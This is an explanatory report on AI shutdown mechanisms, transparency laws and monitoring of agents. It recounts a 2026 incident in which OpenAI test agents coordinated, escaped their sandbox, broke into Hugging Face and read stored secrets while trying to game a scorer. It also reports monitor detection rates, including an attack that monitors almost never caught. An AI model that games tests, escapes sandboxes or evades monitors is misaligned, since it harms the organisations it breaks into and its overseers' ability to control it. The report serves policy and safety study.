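# Shutting down data centres and requiring transparency from frontier AI developers: how the two safeguards work and where they fail

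## What are the two measures, and what do they assume?

A shutdown power allows someone to stop an AI system that has become dangerous, in the extreme case by shutting down the data centre it runs in. A transparency duty requires the company that built the system to disclose how it behaves, how the company manages the risks and what has gone wrong. Lawmakers and researchers often propose the two together for the most capable systems, mainly because an authority needs to know about a dangerous system before it can stop it.

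Bills for both measures came before the US Congress in the summer of 2026. A disclosure proposal was already circulating in June. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

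### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, produce computer code, solve mathematical problems and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Legislators tend to use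 that cost to decide which systems a law covers. Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. Running that file to produce an answer is called inference, and it takes far less computing power than training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do it. This difference matters for shutdowns. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, points out that the sites able to run a frontier model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to produce one. A data hall that only runs a finished model can look like any other tenant's, but a training campus is hard to miss. *What's really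 slowing down the AI buildout*, published by Works in Progress, puts the expected peak demand of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 gigawatts, as much as 313,000 median American homes.

Most people use a model over the internet and never hold its weights. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that turning off a phone therefore does nothing to the AI on its screen. The model runs in a corporate data centre, and the company that runs it earns money while it stays on. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after that, and a shutdown order to its developer would apply only to the copies the developer runs itself.

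A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent takes actions itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "agent" for an AI that, with little or no human oversight, plans towards goals, adapts over many steps and affects its surroundings, for instance by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. A chatbot and an agent may use the same underlying model. Extra software, known as scaffolding, turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a memory and a command line.

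Fortune (2026) reported a small example. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents behave safely, had told her own agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored repeated instructions to stop until she shut it down. The incident ended quickly because Yue was using the agent, saw what it was doing and could shut it down herself. With a commercial frontier system, several companies share those roles.

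### Who stands between a model and its electricity

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to distinguish the roles of the companies involved. A developer licenses its closed model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm trains the model further, turns it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers rent space, power and cooling. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments labelled as consulting fees. It also gives the firm falsified logs. Six kinds of company could intervene, and each controls something different.

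| Party | What it controls | In the leased hall |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights, and any service it runs itself | Its licence limits what the firm may build, but it has no operational control over the modified agent or the hardware |
| Deploying firm | The agent's instructions, permissions and logs | It could stop the agent, but its own monitoring shows nothing wrong |
| Cloud provider | Rented servers and customer accounts | If the firm rents its servers this way, the provider sees a paying customer with verified billing |
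| Data-centre operator | The building, its power and its cooling | It can switch off the hall, but ordinarily has no view of what a tenant's machines are computing |
| Network carriers | The connections in and out | They would have to block every path, and one missed path is enough |
| Utility | The supply from the grid | It can cut off the site, other tenants included, and backup power may keep the machines running |

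Controls close to the model are precise but depend on good information, while those close to the power station require less information about the agent but affect everyone in the building. In this case, the firm with the most precise control has false logs. The utility could act without understanding AI, but has no reason of its own to suspect that anything is happening. Colgan and colleagues treat grid disconnection as the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly step.

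Stopping the system is harder in this case than it would be in many real ones. When a developer serves its own model from its own servers, the first three rows of the table are all the same company, and that company can stop the model without asking anyone. Much of the difficulty in stopping a system comes from the number of firms the work passes through, and would remain even if the agent were not especially clever.

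### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

Shutdown proposals are meant to address loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

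In misuse, a person uses the system for a harmful end, such as writing malicious code. In an ordinary failure, the system works badly, for example by giving false information or producing faulty software. Colgan and colleagues separate both from loss of control because these problems "have owners who can be ordered to act". A court can order a provider to close a criminal's account, and a regulator can tell a company to withdraw a defective product. This distinction is slightly too neat, since the agent in the leased hall also has an owner. But that owner can no longer be sure the agent will stop when told to, and may not even know there is something to stop. Ordering the owner to act is then not enough, and someone has to act on the machines.

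Official definitions of loss of control differ. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Yue's email agent plausibly meets the EU definition, because she could not direct it for a while, but it clearly does not meet the stricter one, because she then switched it off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar comparison and concludes that products already on the market could meet the EU definition but hardly the other.

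Apollo grades loss-of-control events by severity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises the grades as "deviation", which covers harm below the level of national consequences; "bounded" loss of control, which covers severe damage that is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario has no severity scale. It includes any covered system that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

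The wording affects how people interpret real events. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) concluded flatly that OpenAI had lost control in the July breach. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of the bill, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI had told its models to attempt advanced exploitation within a test, but Hugging Face was outside that test. Anthropic, another frontier developer, found similar incidents when it reviewed its own tests, but these were closer to ordinary failure. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, an outside vendor had left open an internet connection that should not have existed, and the models went through it.

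An AI system does not have to intend to escape human control for control to be lost. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial cases, where a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise. An accidental case may end once someone disconnects the agents from each other. An adversarial system adapts to whatever its operators try, so it is the harder test of both measures.

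### The chain from behaviour to shutdown

In its simplest legal form, the shutdown measure requires a company to keep the technical means to stop its model and lets a public authority order the company to use them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, lists these means as stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

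The disclosure measure requires a developer to publish its safety framework, which describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do about them, and to tell an authority when something goes wrong. The proposal described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would also require a safety report before each new frontier model goes into use, and audits by licensed outside organisations. Some of this already happens voluntarily. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

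Somani and colleagues divide an emergency into detection, escalation and containment. Both measures assume this sequence, which can be divided slightly more finely into five steps.

1. Someone notices the behaviour. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that this depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.
2. Someone with authority hears of it. Inside a company that may be an executive; a public authority has to wait for a report, or for the damage to show.
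3. That person gives an order. To do so they must agree that the situation is bad enough, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.
4. The right machines stop. Somebody has to know where they are, be able to reach them, and deal with any backup power.
5. No copy runs elsewhere. If an agent can re-establish itself on other hardware faster than people can detect it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues concede, pulling the plug is unlikely to work.

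Disclosure mostly supports the first two links and provides evidence for the third, while a shutdown power supports the third and fourth. Neither does much directly for the fifth, which depends on how well the developer has guarded its weights and how quickly the earlier links worked. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A report on that schedule would be useful to investigators but would come far too late to help stop an agent that is still running.

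A shutdown works only if five conditions all hold: monitors catch the behaviour in time, reporting laws ensure that someone is told, someone has the legal authority to give the order, the order takes effect on the hardware, and the system is still running only on that hardware. As an illustration, if each condition held nine times in ten and the five were independent, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

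The calculation assumes that the links fail independently, which is doubtful. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause several failures together by deceiving or coercing the people who would order the shutdown, compromising the computers that would carry it out, or falsifying the monitoring so that nobody sees a reason to act. Against such a system, the nine-in-ten figure would also be wrong for every link. How much this matters depends on what systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in its strict sense, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025. Colgan and colleagues, writing in October 2026, saw signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and reported that agents had already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. This bears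 on the first and fourth links, but is well short of defeating all five.

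## What would be switched off, and how?

Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an out-of-control system into six steps, from the most precise to the bluntest. A responder would start at step 1 and move to the next step whenever one fails. Some of the steps leave the computers running.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | What stops if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deploying firm | Nothing yet, but people learn that they need to act |
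| 2 | Cancelling credentials, voluntary network disconnection | Developer, cloud provider | The agent's access to accounts and outside systems |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | The copies that the developer runs |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The machines in the building, or in part of it |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | The agent's contact with the outside, while the machines keep running |
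| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | The outside supply; the machines stop only when backup power does |

The measures are only roughly ordered by force. Cutting a building's network connections comes after shutting the building down, even though it is physically milder because all the machines keep running. It probably comes later because one operator can shut down a building, whereas an authority would have to compel several companies to isolate it.

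### Watching the agent and cancelling its credentials

On the first rung, the developer or the deploying firm watches the agent, using logs, records of its actions and sometimes its written reasoning.

A company can also let the monitor start the shutdown. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face breach, and an AI monitor now follows the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation saves the time people would spend conferring, when a fast agent could continue to act. But the automatic shutdown won't start if the monitor misses the signal that should trigger it.

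*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on handling dangerous models already in use, supports having both automatic and manual triggers. Automatic triggers suit failures that unfold quickly, and they hold a company to thresholds it has promised to respect. Manual triggers suit cases that the monitors and thresholds miss or that call for deliberation. Neither would help much against the agent in the leased hall. An automatic trigger that relied on the agent's falsified logs would never fire, and a person reading them would have no reason to act. Someone outside would have to raise the alarm, most plausibly one of the organisations the agent had broken into.

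Once someone has raised the alarm, the most precise response is to cancel the agent's credentials. A credential is proof of identity that a computer system accepts, such as a password or a digital token. An agent needs credentials to read a mailbox, rent a server or enter a company's database. When a service stops accepting them, the agent loses access to that service while other users keep theirs, though the model itself may still be running. The developer or cloud provider can also voluntarily disconnect the agent's machines from the network.

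Cancelling the agent's credentials works only if somebody has a complete list of them. Nobody has one for the leased hall, because the agent has been creating more credentials under the firm's own verified billing account. Cancelling only the known ones would leave the rest working and might alert the agent. Human intruders pose the same problem, and O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes wait before acting so that they can study an attacker who is unaware of being discovered. Waiting is riskier with this agent, which Colgan and colleagues describe as adapting faster than the defenders. It may create more credentials while the defenders are still compiling the list.

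### Restricting a model without stopping it

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can also restrict the model while it keeps running. O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections and sort those short of shutdown into four groups.

- **Restrictions on users.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts off everyone except an approved list.
- **Limits on frequency.** It caps the number of requests per hour, the calls the model makes to other software, or the number of users or applications. This is throttling.
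- **Restrictions on capability.** It filters dangerous outputs, withdraws customers' ability to train the model further, or shortens the text the model can take into account at once. It can also stop the model from setting its own sub-goals or carrying out tasks.
- **Restrictions on use.** It forbids high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model, or removes access to tools such as a web browser.

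For an agent, the limits on tools and autonomy matter most, because together they can turn it back into something close to a chatbot. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous skill is less dependable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability.

The developer could also revert to an earlier model, provided that the earlier version does not have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot tell whether it does may have to withdraw previous versions as well.

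They illustrate throttling with an invented company that raises its limit on requests per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for ordinary customers, because the agents no longer stall a few minutes into each hour. Journalists then find that political opponents are using such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls. Throttling is a sensible remedy because the harm depends on the volume of requests.

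A second invented case is closer to loss of control. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the copy of the model working on the request hijacks other customers' requests to other copies and replaces them with its own. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of requests return irrelevant answers. Only about a tenth of these go directly to a person, so about 1.5 per cent of all requests produce an error that a customer could report. Over the next hour, the share of irrelevant answers doubles to about 30 per cent.

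Blocking suspicious customers would help little at that point, because the hijacked requests come from legitimate ones. A cap on each customer's requests might slow the spread, but the developer would first have to realise that a run of bad answers was a security incident. O'Brien and colleagues end the case with an emergency shutdown. Both cases are thought experiments, so they show how a developer might choose between measures but not how well those measures work. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that all such restrictions depend on thresholds for using them and on continuous logging.

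### Shutting down the model

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several forms of shutdown. A developer can remove a model from the market, which ends customers' access, or power off the part of the data centre where the model runs. It can also decommission the model by deleting its data or destroying equipment, or impose a moratorium that keeps the model out of use until an independent review approves its return.

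Removing a product from the market leaves the weights intact, and the developer can go on running the model internally. It would not have stopped the agent that broke into Hugging Face while working on one of OpenAI's own tests. To stop such an agent, the developer has to end its running processes. Axios notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

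Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Those times mostly reflect how long the companies took to decide to withdraw the models. Both models were so new that hardly anyone depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer once customers have built a model into their own products. A shutdown could break those products and send the customers to a competitor.

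Keeping some customers connected during a shutdown reduces the damage it does, but attackers may still be able to reach the model. In another invented case, attackers get past a model's safety filters and obtain, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping the service open to approved customers, then shuts it down for everyone because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

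Even a willing developer can stop only the copies it controls. It cannot stop the modified agent in the leased hall, because it licensed the model for private use. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control over access, to take care when partners hold the weights, and to sign contracts that let them restrict a model.

### Shutting down the hall or isolating it

The data-centre operator can stop everything running on the relevant machines by cutting their power, without any access to the model. In a colocation building, the operator knows which space each customer rents, so it could in principle switch off one firm's racks (the cabinets that hold its servers) and leave the other tenants' racks on.

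In the leased hall, this looks like the most promising step. The operator would need only the tenant's name, and would not have to understand the agent or find its credentials. But it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look normal, based on a claim from someone outside the building. Colgan and colleagues expect that an operator might be unwilling, unreachable or itself compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but would take time. The step also affects only the machines in that building, and an agent with access to the firm's billing account may have rented others elsewhere.

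The alternative is to leave the machines on and disconnect them from outside networks. The internet carriers, the exchanges where their networks meet and the colocation operator would each have to block the traffic they carry. Isolation would hamper this particular agent considerably, because it uses the network to reach the hospitals and utilities and to collect its payments. It could keep computing but could not reach them. The machines would also keep their data, which investigators might want.

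But the isolation has to be complete, and Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to compel all these companies as ill-suited, untested or both. The victims would still have to find and close any access the agent had already gained to their systems.

### How a data centre keeps running without the grid

The last option is to cut the power, which is what people usually mean by pulling the plug. A data centre takes its electricity from the grid, but equipment between the grid and the computers is designed to keep them running when the grid fails.

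A data centre's first protection against a loss of grid power is an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes three designs. A centralised UPS typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from a bank of batteries. A decentralised system uses small units in the racks, each of about 3 to 4 kilowatts, so a 30-megawatt hall would need between 7,500 and 10,000 of them. The third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which powers the equipment while a diesel engine starts.

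Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the changeover switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current. On a 60-hertz grid, that is less than 17 thousandths of a second. The batteries then take over, a signal starts the generators, and "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

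NERC explains that batteries only carry the computers through a brief disturbance or, in a complete outage, until a generator starts. The generator then feeds the uninterruptible power supply, and the building can run for as long as it has fuel. Cooling equipment is also critical and sensitive to changes in voltage, so a data centre has to protect it too.

If a utility opened its switch to stop an AI system, it would set off this same sequence. To stop the computers, someone would have to cut the power between the UPS and the racks, or keep the generators from running and wait for the batteries to run out. Both have to be done on the operator's side of the connection, where the utility has no equipment.

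### The Virginia disconnections

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, the grid operator whose area includes Virginia, lists three large transfers to backup power since July 2024 in the territory of one utility, Dominion. Together, these events are a fair test of what happens when many data centres leave the grid at once, though none was an attempt to stop a computer.

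The first began at about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the fault recurred each time. NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during the faults. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, more than the Stargate campus in Texas is expected to use at its peak.

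The data centres had switched themselves to backup power; the utility's equipment had not disconnected them. Many stayed on backup because of a control that counts disturbances. Typically, if it counts three within a minute, it transfers the building to backup and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third disturbance came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours.

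A similar event removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one occurred on the morning of 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two losses, and recorded a fall in demand across its system from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts.

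These events are good evidence that losing the grid does not stop a data centre in the first few hours. They are weaker evidence about a long cut-off, because the operators could reconnect whenever they liked. NERC identified the 2024 demand only as data-centre load, so the event does not establish that halls of AI chips have as much backup power as other halls.

They also suggest that the grid could cope with rung 6, the disconnection of a large campus. A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage, so operators have to reduce generation quickly. In July 2026 PJM lost about three times the Texas campus's expected peak demand and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, against a standard of 30. A planned disconnection of one campus should be easier to manage, although NERC warns that the risk will grow as data centres do.

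### Disconnecting the building from the grid

Existing rules for large electricity users address unwanted disconnections rather than deliberate shutdowns. Grid operators regard the Virginia transfers as a fault in how data centres behave, and want the centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. Texas ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards for data centres and similar users by the end of the year, and PJM expects national ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

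Grid operators also want large users that will cut their demand on request. Savalia argues that data centres could do this with the equipment they already have, since they have twice dropped gigawatts of demand in under a minute. He wants the next drop to happen "because a grid operator asked" and paid for it. A data centre can fully meet such a request by switching to its own generators, which cuts its demand on the network to zero while its computers keep running. A remote disconnection switch installed to protect the grid would have the same limitation, however quickly it worked.

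Colgan and colleagues therefore call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". They think people would most want to use it in a mid-level emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware but nobody can shut down the software. The law is also an obstacle in such a case. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that authorities might eventually obtain a court order to disconnect a data centre, but perhaps too late to prevent an agent from copying itself. In a graver emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but the generators would still start when the grid power was cut.

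If the utility disconnected the leased hall, every tenant would switch to backup power and the agent would keep running. The operator could then stop the generators or cut power to the firm's racks, but an operator willing to do that could have switched off those racks at rung 4, without involving the utility or the other tenants. If the operator refused, the grid cut-off would stop the agent only when the generators ran out of fuel, and only if nobody delivered more.

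## How would dangerous behaviour be noticed in time?

Someone has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can cancel an agent's credentials or switch off the servers it runs on. The developer is usually best placed to notice. Whether it does so in time depends on how much of the agent's activity it monitors and how its staff respond to alerts.

### What a monitor can watch

The most direct signals are the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the calls it makes to other software. Network traffic shows which machines it contacts, and can reveal that it is scanning for a way in. Credential records show which accounts it uses and whether it has created new ones. Security teams already watch all of these for human intruders. AI adds one more signal, the model's written reasoning, which may show that an agent is about to go beyond its task.

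There is far too much of this material for people to read, so developers use other AI models as monitors. A live monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can block it. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards, when it can only help to limit the damage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes what happens after an offline monitor flags a transcript. Human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response, though filters may discard some flagged transcripts before a reviewer sees them.

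A dangerous session can therefore continue because the monitor misses it, a filter drops it, or a person reviews it and allows it. The last of these happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

The timeline of the July 2026 breach comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. METR, which evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the response times come only from OpenAI's own account.

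OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still reach a shared internal store of software packages. Some of their tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for another way to get a passing score.

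About 1,200 agents found one another through the package store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a flaw in the store, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to get into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 production machines. They went from the first of these machines to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

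Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) wrote that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Neither account suggests the agents wanted to do harm, so a monitor looking for malice might have found nothing. But METR saw agents acknowledge in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a monitor could have detected that.

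| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes in the package store, then reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning; on-call staff investigated and let the test continue |
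| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover, took the store offline and began to rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt store | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and moved through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC; responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
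| 20–29 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, blocked the test and shut down the models |

The first signs came more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. An ordinary security tool detected the scanning within a day of the takeover, and responders traced it to the right test. They understood that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

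On 5 July responders found much more, including an unauthorised user with lasting access. They treated it as a security flaw, repaired the store and reported the weakness to its manufacturer. The incident response leaders did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its detection system uses a language model to sort through security data, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system raised the alarm by connecting several signals. The alarm came from a victim, as it probably would in the leased hall, but a victim sees only its own machines. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was attacking it but not which model was behind it, so it did not know which developer to contact. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July,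 but only as a customer asking about its own data.

OpenAI began stopping the tests six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also gained full control of an underlying machine.

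Shutting down the models took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to that model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family that staff had since found. OpenAI owned these models and had strong reasons to stop them. Some of the ten days may reflect its priorities, but the delay also suggests that a large developer may not immediately know where all copies of its models are running.

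### OpenAI's half-hour rule

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and less in research such as these tests. It has since extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

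If the alert on 19 July had paged the teams at once, the half-hour rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders knew that alarm was real but thought the behaviour was tolerable. The rule would have helped then only if OpenAI had already classed such behaviour as severe, and the company is still developing the framework that defines which behaviour requires which response. Legislators have the same problem when they define which incidents trigger a shutdown.

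OpenAI claims that, with the monitoring it has now, its security staff would have received an urgent alert over a day ahead of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR did not check this claim. OpenAI had also improved its monitors after studying this incident, so catching it again is an easier test than catching a new one. The company does not give a false-alarm rate. Even a day's warning might have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, because agents were already running commands inside that customer's application on 9 July.

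### How much do monitors catch?

Developers test a monitor by giving it synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and counting how many it flags. Anthropic published detailed results from such tests in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it used internally in the spring of 2026. The monitor was another Claude model that read both the agent's instructions and its output.

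| Test | Share the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, in which a model attempts a harmful side task | 94–97% |
| 69 sessions in which Mythos Preview achieved such a side objective | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases with three trials each | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
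| The most difficult variant of MonitorBench Hard | 32% |
| The best attack strategy that a METR tester devised | about 0% |

The high figures come mostly from attacks that nobody had designed against this monitor. A METR tester who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses found a strategy that the monitor almost never caught. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them, and the monitor held up against 14 of 15 groups of model-written attacks. But Anthropic concedes that this protection relies significantly on obscurity, so it should weaken as models get better at working out how a monitor behaves.

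A monitor's flag warns no one until it reaches a human reviewer. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag an attack but not how often the flagged attack gets through the later filters to a reviewer. In its one test of this, Anthropic planted only five attack transcripts in a day's traffic, and four reached a reviewer. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both, but the later filters passed neither to a reviewer.

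OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence that the monitor works if employees catch only the obvious cases. It recommends that companies also publish the time between an attack and its detection, which may matter more for a shutdown than the detection rate.

Detection rates also apply only to what the monitor reads. Anthropic's monitor read 25 per cent of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in that other traffic. At that sampling rate, a monitor that flags 90 per cent of what it reads would catch fewer than one in 500 individual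 actions, although a long session gives it more chances. The same commentary describes agents that ran outside the monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff discovered them because one had deleted a large number of jobs.

The clearest evidence of this gap is four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which left ample time to intervene. Anthropic found three of them only in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts, and the fourth, from January, was discovered in August. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them partly to the models' recklessness and biased reasoning.

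Anthropic has since built live monitors that, in its own tests, reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents. These are substantial improvements, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, tested its new monitors on incidents it already knew about.

### Can a monitor trust what a model writes?

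An agent's written reasoning is worth monitoring because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face breach were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's scorer. If models were always this explicit, a monitor that read all their reasoning could detect such plans fairly easily.

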